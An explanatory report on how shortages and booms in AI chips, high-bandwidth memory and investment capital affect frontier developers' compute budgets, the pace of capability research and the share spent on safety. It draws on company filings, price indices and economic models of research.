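# How chip, data and capital shocks affect frontier AI development and spending on safety

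## What do frontier developers buy, and what counts as a supply shock?

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best-known examples. Frontier developers depend on computing chips, training data and investors' money, and the supply of each can change quickly. A supply shock is an abrupt rise or fall in the price or available quantity of one of these inputs, so a sudden increase in capital counts as one, as does a chip shortage.

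These shocks can affect safety as well as the pace of progress. The companies that build the most capable models also do much of the work to make those models less likely to cause serious harm, and they use the same chips and budgets for both. A shortage or a boom may therefore unintentionally change how much safety work they do. The direction of the change is hard to predict. A developer short of chips might cut safety research first, or it might postpone a large training run and leave its safety staff with more time.

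### What goes into a model

Frontier developers spend the most on compute, which means either the processing that AI chips do or the chip capacity that does it. Chips also need buildings and a great deal of electricity. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry's inputs, estimates in *The finances of AI* that a typical data centre drawing one gigawatt costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of owning one. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their hardware from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory are part of parent companies that own enormous amounts of hardware.

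Frontier developers have relatively few staff. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter thezvi, puts Anthropic's headcount at about 5,300 in September 2026, when its revenue over the preceding twelve months was $35 billion. Capital pays for the other inputs. The largest developers plan infrastructure that costs tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well above their current profits, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). They therefore need outside money to keep growing at the recent rate.

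Data is different from the rest, because money and chips can only partly stand in for it. The reason lies in the scaling laws, which are formulas that researchers fit to many training runs in order to predict how good a larger model will be. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind gave the best-known one in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token (a fragment of text), so lower is better. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that remains however large N and D become, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a bigger model and more data.

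A small example shows why model size and dataset size should grow together. Suppose both exponents are one third, roughly what Hoffmann and colleagues found, and the two shrinking terms each start at 0.10. A developer then gets 64 times as much compute. If it makes the model and the dataset each 8 times larger, both terms halve and the avoidable error falls from 0.20 to 0.10. If it has no more data and makes the model 64 times larger instead, the first term falls to 0.025 but the second stays at 0.10, for a total of 0.125. Without more data, further compute can't reduce the total below 0.10. Hoffmann and colleagues saw the same effect in practice when their model with 70 billion parameters beat one with 280 billion that had used about the same compute and far less data.

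The formula covers only initial training on text, and loss is just a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers with many customers also tend to train a smaller model on more data than the formula recommends, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* reports that the final training run, which produces the named model, takes only a minority of research compute. Much of the rest goes to earlier experiments.

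### Three uses for the same chips

Three kinds of work compete for a developer's compute. Inference serves customers by running a trained model to answer questions or write code. Capability research makes models more able, and safety research makes them less likely to cause harm. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) requires the three shares to add up to 100 percent, so an extra percentage point for safety has to come from customers or capability research. His reference case gives 50 percent to capability research, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. These figures are assumptions, though he chose them with some real accounts in mind.

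Anthropic published the fullest such accounts in October 2026 in its registration statement, the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure and had revenue of $16.3 billion. The Indian Express calculated that this spending was 55 percent of revenue, down from 201 percent a year earlier. Serving paying customers cost $2.38 billion, or at most 27 percent of the compute bill, according to the table accompanying Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Gan puts that share at no more than 38 percent for 2025.

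The other 73 percent includes free use of Claude, Anthropic's model, and the company's own use of it, as well as training and research. Tom's Hardware estimates that free access cost at most $640 million, which leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two thirds of the total, for training, research and internal use together. Outsiders can't split that figure much further. Internal use is also hard to classify, because some of it, such as an engineer having Claude write training code, is capability research. The remainder also includes safety research, which Anthropic estimates took about 6 percent of its research compute in one week.

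Customers also did not lose chips as their share fell. Spending on paying customers was $1.02 billion in the first half of 2025 and had more than doubled by the first half of 2026. Spending on everything else grew about fivefold over the same period.

Anthropic describes its compute as one interchangeable pool and says that customers have wanted more than it could supply, so it could have sold some of the compute it used for research. Gan infers that the company values its last unit of research compute more than the revenue that unit would earn from customers. The inference seems fair if the pool is as interchangeable as Anthropic describes, and it means that the split between research and customers is largely a decision and could change. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, for example, gave research the larger share of its compute in 2024 but divided its compute about evenly between research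 and inference in 2025.

How much a rise in compute prices affects a developer's budget depends on how much of that budget goes to compute. Epoch AI broke down the expenses of three companies in early 2026, Anthropic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The two Chinese companies had just gone public and so had to publish detailed accounts. The percentages below are calculated from Epoch AI's dollar figures.

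| Share of total expenses | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference compute | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30% (with other costs) | 15% | 23% |
| Other | counted under staff | 27% | 15% |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The Anthropic column uses press reports of the company's projections, which the later filing corrects. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reported that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in operating expenses on compute and infrastructure in 2025. That is 58 percent, while Epoch AI's figures imply 70 percent, though part of the gap may come from what each total includes. Compute is still more than half of expenses at all three companies. At 58 percent, a 10 percent rise in the price of compute would add nearly 6 percent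 to Anthropic's costs if it kept using the same amount.

### Kinds of shock

Whether a change counts as a shock depends on what the developer had planned for. OpenAI reports that its computing capacity drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. If a developer in that position plans for its capacity to triple again and it only doubles, the developer has a third less capacity than its research plans assumed.

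A price shock makes chips more expensive, but a developer can still buy as many as it is willing to pay for. In a quantity shock, it can't get more in time at any price. Real shortages usually combine the two. Anthropic orders most of its capacity long before it needs it, and that capacity doesn't grow when demand surges. It then turns to short-term compute, which "typically carries a higher cost per unit", according to a filing quoted by Tom's Hardware. When short-term compute also runs out, the market price is no longer a good guide to scarcity. The real value of an hour of chip time is then whatever the developer gives up by not using it elsewhere, which economists call its shadow price.

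A surge in demand can cause the same shortage even when supply doesn't fall. In late 2025 Anthropic's coding tool became so popular that the company ran short of compute, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource*. Anthropic responded with a series of deals, and its purchase and lease obligations reached $900.9 billion by November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Demand may be outgrowing supply across the industry too. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites an informal estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold. A gap that widens over years is a trend rather than a shock, but it leaves less spare compute to absorb a shock when one comes.

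The effect of a shock also depends on who else is hit. A worldwide rise in chip prices raises every developer's costs, though unevenly, and may leave their relative positions much the same, while a shock to one developer changes them. For example, Anthropic rents capacity from SpaceXAI, and from early 2027 either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice. SpaceXAI is also a frontier developer, so if it took the chips back, Anthropic would lose capacity and a rival could gain it. A developer that falls behind alone probably has more reason to economise on safety than one whose competitors have all slowed down too.

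Supply shocks also differ in duration. A developer can wait out a short disruption by postponing a training run or drawing on savings. Anthropic, for example, had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments in mid-2026. A lasting change requires different plans, perhaps smaller models or new suppliers. Developers often can't tell at the time which kind they face. In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a "cone of uncertainty" around how much computing power the company would need, so wide that "it's hard to avoid making a mistake".

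Some slowdowns have nothing to do with supply. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft. From outside, that delay would look much like a chip shortage, but anyone who counts it as a supply shock will draw the wrong conclusion about the effects of shortages.

### How a shock reaches safety work

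A shock can change safety work by changing how much a developer can buy in total. If the price of compute doubles and the budget stays fixed, the developer can buy half as much compute, and if it divides that compute in the same proportions as before, safety research shrinks along with everything else. A large increase in investment has the opposite effect.

The other route is through the safety tax, the performance that a developer gives up to make a system safe. A shock can change how much performance the developer loses for the next unit of safety, even if its budget stays the same. Gan assumes that the speed of capability research rises with the square root of the compute behind it. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, with 50 in capability research. Moving one unit from there to safety slows capability research by about 1 percent. If a shortage halves all of the developer's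 compute, capability research has 25 units, and moving one unit to run the same safety experiment slows it by about 2 percent.

That does not settle what the developer will do. Moving 1 percent of its total compute to safety slows research by about 1 percent both before and after the shortage, so a developer that thinks in proportions has no reason to change safety's share. Some safety work also depends mostly on people and needs very little compute, so it becomes relatively cheap when chips are expensive. A shortage can therefore push safety spending in either direction.

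### Spending, share and need

When people say that a company is spending more or less on safety, they may mean the amount or the share. Safety spending is the amount of money, staff time and compute that goes into safety work. The safety share is that amount as a fraction of a stated total.

Suppose a developer has a research budget of $1 billion and spends $100 million of it on safety. The next year investors provide more money, the research budget rises to $4 billion, and safety gets $200 million. Safety spending has doubled, but its share of the budget has fallen from 10 percent to 5, so the company can truthfully report an increase and its critics a decrease. Growth alone can raise the amount that goes to safety while the share stays the same. In the scenario that Gan models, compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share amounts to twice as much compute after half a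 year.

Safety's share of spending also depends on which total it is measured against. If Anthropic had spent $300 million (an invented figure) on compute for safety in the first half of 2026, that would have been about 5 percent of its spending on compute for training, research and internal use, 3 percent of its spending on all compute, and under 2 percent of its revenue.

Safety need is the spending that the size of the risk and the effect of the money would justify. It can't be worked out from the amount or the share alone. Suppose the developer above needed to spend $150 million in the first year, and so fell $50 million short. If its new models are much more dangerous and the need rises to $600 million, the gap grows to $400 million even though the developer has doubled its spending. If the need stays at $150 million, because the new models bring no new danger or because researchers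 have found cheaper methods, the $200 million it now spends is more than enough, even at half the share. Need is by far the hardest of the three to measure, because it depends on the probability of harms that have not happened yet and on how well untested precautions would work.

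## Why do AI chips run short, and how do developers respond?

AI chips run short because demand for them can double in months, while the factories that make them and the power connections they need take years to build. Getting a working chip into a data centre also depends on several industries, and the one with the least capacity limits how many chips developers get. Suppose that in one month factories can make processors for 100 chips, packaging lines can assemble 80, and memory makers can supply 60. Developers then get 60 chips. Doubling the packaging lines would add none, and more memory would raise the total to 80 at most.

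### From wafer to data centre

Nvidia designs most of the chips that AI developers use, while Google and Amazon also design their own. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures such chips in factories called fabs. At the end of 2025 TSMC estimated how much equipment it would need to meet demand in 2026. The estimate rose to 1.5 times the original within a quarter, and to 1.9 times by July. Cliff Hou, the company's deputy co-chief operating officer, said that building nearly 20 fabs at once was still not enough to meet demand, according to UDN's *台積電：AI產能追不上需求 20座晶圓廠同時蓋廠也不夠應付* (2026). Caution probably slows expansion too, since a chipmaker that builds for a peak in demand may have idle factories a few years later. TSMC raised its sales forecast in October but left its 2026 capital budget at $60 billion to $64 billion, as Focus Taiwan's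 *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported.

The next step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) through connections dense enough to keep it supplied with data. TSMC calls its method CoWoS. A shortage of packaging can delay deliveries even when the processors are ready. Packaging tools now take up to eight months to arrive, compared with three to six before, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. Nvidia's Blackwell chips also reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous Hopper generation, so part of any new testing capacity goes to longer tests rather than more chips. TSMC also has to fly the advanced wafers it makes in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, which adds further delay, as TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) explains.

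TSMC expects its advanced packaging capacity to grow by more than 80 percent a year through 2027 (Chang and Chao, 2026, *TSMC touts advanced packaging, 2nm progress at tech symposium*). Outside estimates vary widely. Tom's Hardware cites a little over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027, while Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia, Chipmakers Face Higher Costs?* (2026) gives more than 130,000 in 2026 and 200,000 in 2027. These estimates imply growth of somewhere between 50 and 115 percent from 2026 to 2027. Some customers are turning to Intel instead, but analysts expect it to package the equivalent of only 15,000 to 20,000 wafers a month in 2027.

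Finished chips need a building with cooling and a large electricity supply. Big data centres can take years to build, and utilities struggle to supply them with power. Anthropic's prospectus lists permits, lawsuits and supply chain disruption among the possible causes of late power connections, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026). In June 2026 the US energy regulator ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centres and other large users, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). S&P Global Energy cites an estimate that the world will need more than 60 gigawatts of extra data-centre capacity by the end of 2030 just to house the AI servers manufacturers expect to ship. That is over thirty times OpenAI's capacity at the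 end of 2025.

### How the tightest limit moved

In 2023, after ChatGPT's release had raised demand, packaging was the main limit on the supply of AI chips, because TSMC could make processors faster than it could package them. By October 2025, memory had become a second limit. SK hynix, the South Korean company that makes more than half of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), had already sold all the memory it would produce in 2026 (Jacobs, 2025, *SK Hynix sells out DRAM, NAND, and HBM capacity into 2026*). The company said that Stargate, OpenAI's planned data-centre project, would alone need more than twice as much HBM as the whole industry could make at the time.

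Packaging stayed scarce when memory ran short. TSMC is reportedly considering charging 10 to 20 percent more for packaging, and 5 to 10 percent more for advanced wafers in 2027. Analysts at Macquarie, a bank, expect the price of HBM to more than double in 2027, according to UDN's *SK海力士財報超狂 上季獲利激增逾六倍攀新高 喊記憶體短缺至2030年* (2026). Judging by price, memory is now the scarcest input, though price is an imperfect guide because TSMC may be charging its regular customers less than they would be willing to pay.

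### The memory shortage

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a form of DRAM, the working memory in computers, and it competes with ordinary DRAM for factory capacity. Micron, the main American producer, stacks 12 to 16 layers of memory. The vertical connections between layers take up space, so a wafer holds fewer bits, and one bad layer can spoil a stack. *How AI boom is exhausting memory supply, sending RAM prices soaring* (Sharma, 2026) reports that each bit of HBM uses capacity that could have made about three bits of conventional memory. If a factory that can make 100 units of ordinary memory switches 30 units of that capacity to HBM, it gets only 10 units of HBM, and its total output falls to 80.

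As a result, memory for phones and PCs becomes scarce, which affects the price of HBM. A factory that gives up three bits of ordinary memory for each bit of HBM needs to earn roughly three times as much per bit of HBM to make the switch worthwhile. When ordinary memory becomes 50 percent more expensive, that break-even price also rises by 50 percent. This may partly explain why Macquarie expects such a large increase.

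Prices of ordinary memory rose very quickly. In January 2026 TrendForce, a research firm, expected average DRAM prices to rise by 50 to 55 percent in one quarter. The increases have since slowed, partly because phone and PC makers are buying less. *Demand destruction is now measurable* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a compilation that the AI model Claude wrote at Hetzscholdt's request, cites a TrendForce forecast of 10 to 15 percent for the last quarter of 2026. If that figure is right, prices would still be rising at a rate of roughly 45 to 75 percent a year. Macquarie estimates that memory now accounts for about a third of spending on AI data centres. If all memory doubled in price and nothing else changed, the same data centre would cost about a third more.

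Analysts estimate that supply will meet only about 60 percent of HBM demand by the end of 2027, Maruccia writes in *Chipmakers on track to meet only 60% of AI memory demand*, citing Nikkei Asia. He adds that manufacturers would need to raise output by about 12 percent a year to close the gap, but the research firm Counterpoint expects 7.5 percent. These numbers don't fit together. If supply met 60 percent of demand, closing the gap would take two thirds more output, but two years of growth at 12 percent instead of 7.5 would add only about 9 percent. Perhaps the growth rates refer to all memory and the 60 percent to HBM alone. Demand is also hard to measure in a shortage, because buyers who expect to receive only part of an order may ask for more than they need. The estimate is better evidence that the gap is large than of its exact size.

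Suppliers disagree about how long the shortage will last. SK hynix expects it to persist through 2030, according to TechRadar's *'Supply shortage to persist through 2030'* (2026). According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* (2026), the company also describes its output as effectively sold out through 2029, but signed contracts cover only slightly more than half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity. The rest of the claim is based on talks with customers. Samsung has sold its HBM for 2027 and expects a tight market through 2028.

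These companies profit when investors believe in a long shortage. Samsung's shares fell by as much as 6.2 percent on the morning it gave its shorter forecast, according to The Business Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening, keeps investors in suspense on returns* (2026), though investors were also disappointed about dividends and share buybacks. Still, most new factories will not open until 2027 or 2028, so the shortage seems unlikely to ease much before then, though the case that it will last until 2030 is weaker.

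### What it costs to rent a chip

Developers that rent AI chips pay by the GPU-hour, which is the use of one chip for one hour. Rents usually fall as a chip ages, but in 2026 they rose even for old models. The table shows rental prices for Nvidia's H100, a Hopper chip, and the newer B200, a Blackwell chip. The January and August figures come from UDN's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026) gives the list prices of Nebius, a company that rents out AI chips. The other figures come from two EconoTimes articles, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

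| Date in 2026 | Type of price | H100, per hour | B200, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Silicon Data index | just under $2 | just under $5 |
| Early August | Silicon Data index | nearly $3 | $5.50–5.80 |
| From 1 October | Nebius list price | $4.50 | $8.50 |
| Mid-October | Index of actual transactions | $2.74 | – |
| Mid-October | Median advertised price | $3.53 | – |
| 28 November | Implied market price | – | $9.52 |

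In October the list price of an H100 at Nebius was 64 percent above the transaction index, so comparing different rows can mislead. Changes within one index are more reliable, though they also depend on the date. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports that rents for the H200, a later Hopper chip, had risen 160 percent since January on an index by the start-up Ornn, while *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives a rise of 143 percent on the same index. H100 and B200 rents fell by about 23 percent early in the year and then recovered. Both articles took the figures from the investment firm a16z, whose crypto fund led an early investment in Ornn, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*.

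### What developers did

Anthropic is the best-documented case, and its customers were the first to notice the shortage. Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion* reports that the company limited free use and raised some prices when its coding tool became popular in 2025. Paying customers also faced message caps and tighter limits at peak hours, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. Serving customers does not seem to have taken capacity from training, since the rest of Anthropic's compute spending grew faster than the part spent on customers.

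In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre with more than 220,000 GPUs, from its rival SpaceX. Anthropic used the deal to double the five-hour limits on its coding tool and remove the peak-hour reductions, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026), so customers gained most directly. SpaceX gave up capacity that it could have used for its own model, Grok, but the site's mix of chip types reportedly made it a poor place to train models. A better sign that capability research gave way at SpaceX is that Elon Musk reportedly told engineers to put revenue per GPU ahead of benchmark scores, according to Sen's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates*.

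Developers have also tried to secure supply well in advance. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, and most of its large contracts can't be cancelled unless the supplier fails to deliver. In October 2025, OpenAI signed preliminary agreements for memory directly with the manufacturers SK hynix and Samsung. Memory makers now also ask for financial guarantees. Micron's customers had pledged $32 billion under 26 long-term agreements by autumn 2026, according to The Tribune's *Global memory deficit set to prolong Korean chip supercycle through 2028*. It is unclear how much of that came directly from AI developers, since cloud companies and chip designers also buy memory.

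Companies that design their own chips, as Google and Amazon do, depend less on Nvidia, but this gives them less protection against the shortage itself, because custom chips also need advanced packaging. Anthropic spreads its work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which lets it use whatever capacity it can find. It has also begun to lease data centres through partners that supply the land and power, so that it depends less on cloud companies that compete with it.

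Some suppliers dropped products altogether. Micron, for example, closed Crucial, its consumer memory brand, to save supply for AI customers. Anthropic's reported cuts were milder, and by September it was lowering what customers paid. The company says its Opus 5.5 model reduced the cost of a task by about 40 percent, through a lower price and greater efficiency.

None of these accounts reports that safety research lost capacity, but they probably wouldn't show such a loss, because Anthropic does not disclose how it decides who gets its compute.

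### Do shortages favour the richest developers?

Memory makers give priority to AI and server customers, who are less sensitive to price, and TSMC may charge up to 25 percent more for some capacity beyond a customer's original allocation. SpaceX charged small renters $15 to $15.50 an hour for Blackwell chips until November, when it cut the price to between $10 and $12, closer to what Anthropic and Google already paid. Small renters had therefore been paying perhaps a quarter to a half more than those two companies for the same kind of chip.

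But developers can't buy capacity that nobody has built, however much money they have. Even Google, which has a lot of its own hardware, rents capacity from SpaceX for about $920 million a month. Anthropic could raise money easily but still struggled to get enough capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, partly because those companies increasingly saw it as a competitor, according to dpa-AFX's *Anthropic Faces Cloud Capacity Challenges As AI Spending Soars* (2026).

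Customers who had signed fixed-price contracts before the shortage paid less than the market rate in 2026. A small company that had locked in January's rental price for an H100 would have paid about a third less in August than a rich company renting one for the first time. Shortages seem to favour developers that commit early, which is easier for rich developers because suppliers trust them to keep paying for years.

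### The risk of overcapacity

The delays that cause a shortage can later cause a glut. Suppliers commit to new factories when prices are high, but the factories open two or three years later, when demand may have changed. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) raises this risk for memory. TSMC's packaging capacity may double between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, while new memory plants are opening.

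A few prices had already weakened by late 2026. Besides SpaceX's cut, contract rents for some of Nvidia's newest chips fell by 10 percent in November, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, cited in Trading Center's *Nvidia, noleggi GPU in calo del 10% secondo SemiAnalysis*. SemiAnalysis also reported that Anthropic would not renew its rental of about 50,000 H200 chips from SpaceX. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has confirmed this, and Musk says Anthropic will very likely keep renting and may want much more. SpaceX was offering those chips to new customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, compared with a market price of $6.53.

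This looks more like cooling in one part of the market than the end of the shortage. CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026) reports that New Street Research, an analysis firm, thinks SpaceX merely brought small customers' prices closer to those of large ones. The article also says new US export rules have freed some capacity in Asia. Musk says rents for large, well-connected groups of chips are still rising, although he has chips to rent out. Even $5 for an H200 is more than the $4.50 Nebius listed before October. Investors are less sure that the boom will last. Inc. Russia reported that SK hynix's shares were still almost 50 percent below their mid-year peak after the company announced record profits.

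If chips became plentiful, committing early would become a disadvantage, because developers with fixed contracts would keep paying prices set during the shortage while latecomers rented the same chips for less. Anthropic will soon be able to leave its SpaceX rental at short notice, but its minimum payments to Amazon and Google continue into the 2030s whether or not it uses the chips.

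## How much does a compute shortage slow capability progress?

How much a compute shortage slows capability progress depends mostly on how long the shortage lasts. If a developer loses half its compute once, and its compute then grows as fast as before, it probably falls several months behind. If compute grows more slowly for years, the delay keeps lengthening, and one published forecast estimates a delay of seven years for some capabilities. Both figures depend on how far researchers, human or AI, can make up for missing chips, and nobody has measured that well.

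### Three routes from compute to capability

Compute raises capability through larger training runs, through experiments that lead to better algorithms, and through extra computation when someone uses a finished model.

A compute shortage can affect the use of finished models within a day. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, which takes more chip time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in initial training compute. A developer short of inference capacity can ration this reasoning, but its customers will get worse answers from the same model until the developer has enough chips again.

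Cuts to experiments take longer to show. Researchers find fewer improvements from the first week, but outsiders notice only months later, when the developer releases a model that lacks the improvements researchers would have found. These cuts may slow progress more than any other effect of a shortage, because experiments use most of the research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took only 10 percent.

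Final training runs use only a small part of a developer's compute, so a developer can often protect its next model by taking chips from experiments. If it can't, it has to train the model with less compute or run the remaining chips for longer. But Epoch AI's *Longest training run* argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. A developer that had planned a five-month run would therefore struggle to make up for losing half its chips by training for ten months.

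### What happens when research compute halves

Gan's square-root rule is the e = 0.5 case of a simple model in which the pace of research is proportional to research compute raised to the power e. The exponent is an elasticity, so under Gan's rule one percent more compute makes research about half a percent faster. The table shows what happens when research compute halves and nothing else changes.

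| Exponent e | Pace after halving | Time for research that used to take 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84% | 14.3 months |
| 0.5 | 71% | 17.0 months |
| 0.75 | 59% | 20.2 months |
| 1 | 50% | 24.0 months |

These delays are much shorter if compute keeps growing. Gan considers research that would take 18 months at full speed, with an exponent e of 0.5. Halving the share of compute that goes to research delays completion by 7.5 months if total compute stays constant, but by only 4.1 months if it doubles every six months, because chips are more plentiful by the time the slower developer reaches the later stages. With e at 1, Gan's formula gives delays of 18 months with constant compute and 5.4 months with doubling.

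If a developer's compute doubles every six months, a one-off loss of half of it delays capability progress by at most about six months, whatever the exponent relating progress to compute. As long as growth continues at the old rate, the developer will have in six months the compute it would have had today. A shortage that reduces the growth rate can cause a delay with no such limit.

Developers' spending gives a rough estimate of the exponent. A developer that spends its research budget well should gain as much from its last dollar of compute as from its last dollar of salaries. Cunningham and colleagues show that the elasticity of research effort to each input then equals that input's share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would leave about two thirds for compute and put the exponent near 0.67. The expenses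 of Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai give 0.58 to 0.75, counting only research compute and staff.

The true exponent is probably somewhat lower, because parallel research efforts partly duplicate one another. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a separate parameter for this, so doubling all research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. Gan's assumption of 0.5 therefore looks reasonable. But the spending shortcut works only for small changes. After a large loss, the slowdown depends on what researchers can do without the chips.

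### Can researchers replace compute?

Researchers with fewer chips can choose their experiments more carefully and test ideas on small models. But they may eventually need a large experiment to find out whether an idea works, and more thinking can't replace it. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how much the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes. If it is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can largely make up for a lack of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the whole process.

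Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. Whitfill and Wu measured how much the companies increased their compute per employee in response and got an elasticity of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes.

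They then tried a version in which the useful input is the number of experiments near the size of the best current models. These experiments became more expensive as models grew, even though each calculation got cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The table applies Whitfill and Wu's formula to a developer that loses half its research compute, assuming that research compute and researchers count equally at the start. The two are substitutes if the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

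| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort, same researchers | Research effort, ten times the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 73% of the original | 411% |
| 1 | 71% | 224% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

If its research staff stays the same, the developer keeps between half and three quarters of its research effort. The estimates differ enormously only if the research workforce grows tenfold. No company could hire that many people quickly, but one might achieve that growth with AI systems.

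We can't tell from the data which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year, though the two figures may define training differently. A fixed ratio also means the number of frontier experiments never changes in their data, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The second estimate relies on weaker data than the first, although its premise is more realistic because developers do need to test ideas at close to full size.

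A direct test would randomly assign research teams different amounts of compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this test and a cheaper alternative, which is to ask research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

AI systems that do research also need chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months, so AI labour is already competing with experiments for hardware. If a developer lost half its chips and wanted to run ten times as many AI researchers on the same share of its compute, each would have a twentieth as much compute as before.

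Some researchers still expect AI systems to get around the shortage by making algorithms more efficient, so that the same chips can run more AI systems doing research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes that there is a good chance limited compute won't slow this process, though it is, by its own description, a rough research note.

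Cunningham and colleagues calculate how much AI would have to speed up AI research for progress to accelerate without more compute or staff. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale for comparing models. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds about 6.5 points, and efficiency has historically grown about as fast as the research effort behind it. Progress would therefore sustain itself only if each extra point made research about 15 percent more productive. In one survey, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude, whose score had risen by about 16 points since early 2025. That works out to 9 percent per point, and the fourfold figure is probably too high. These figures suggest that AI progress still depends on growing compute and staff, although the gain per point seems to be rising and could pass 15 percent.

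### Algorithms that work better at scale

Gundlach and colleagues found that a compute shortage probably slows algorithmic progress too, because a better algorithm can save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design that it replaced after 2017. They trained small versions of both and measured how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The Transformer needed about an eighth as much as the LSTM at an easy target and 1/29 as much at a harder one. If the trend held up to the training budgets of 2023, the Transformer would need 1/352 as much.

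They also estimated that the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended gave a 3.7-fold efficiency gain in 2023, and this gain also grows with scale. Together the two changes account for 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could reconstruct, measured in doublings. Removing several of the smaller improvements made since 2017, such as newer ways of encoding word order, made the Transformer less efficient by a roughly constant factor at every scale they tested.

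Much of what looked like steady algorithmic progress may have come from using more compute on a few good ideas. If so, a shortage would reduce the benefit of known algorithms and make new ones harder to find, because an algorithm that helps only in large models can look unimpressive in a small test.

The largest model in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, so the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation. The study stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning and reasoning models. They also did not run experiments on better training data, which may partly explain why their estimate of the total gain, 3,360-fold, is lower than an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold.

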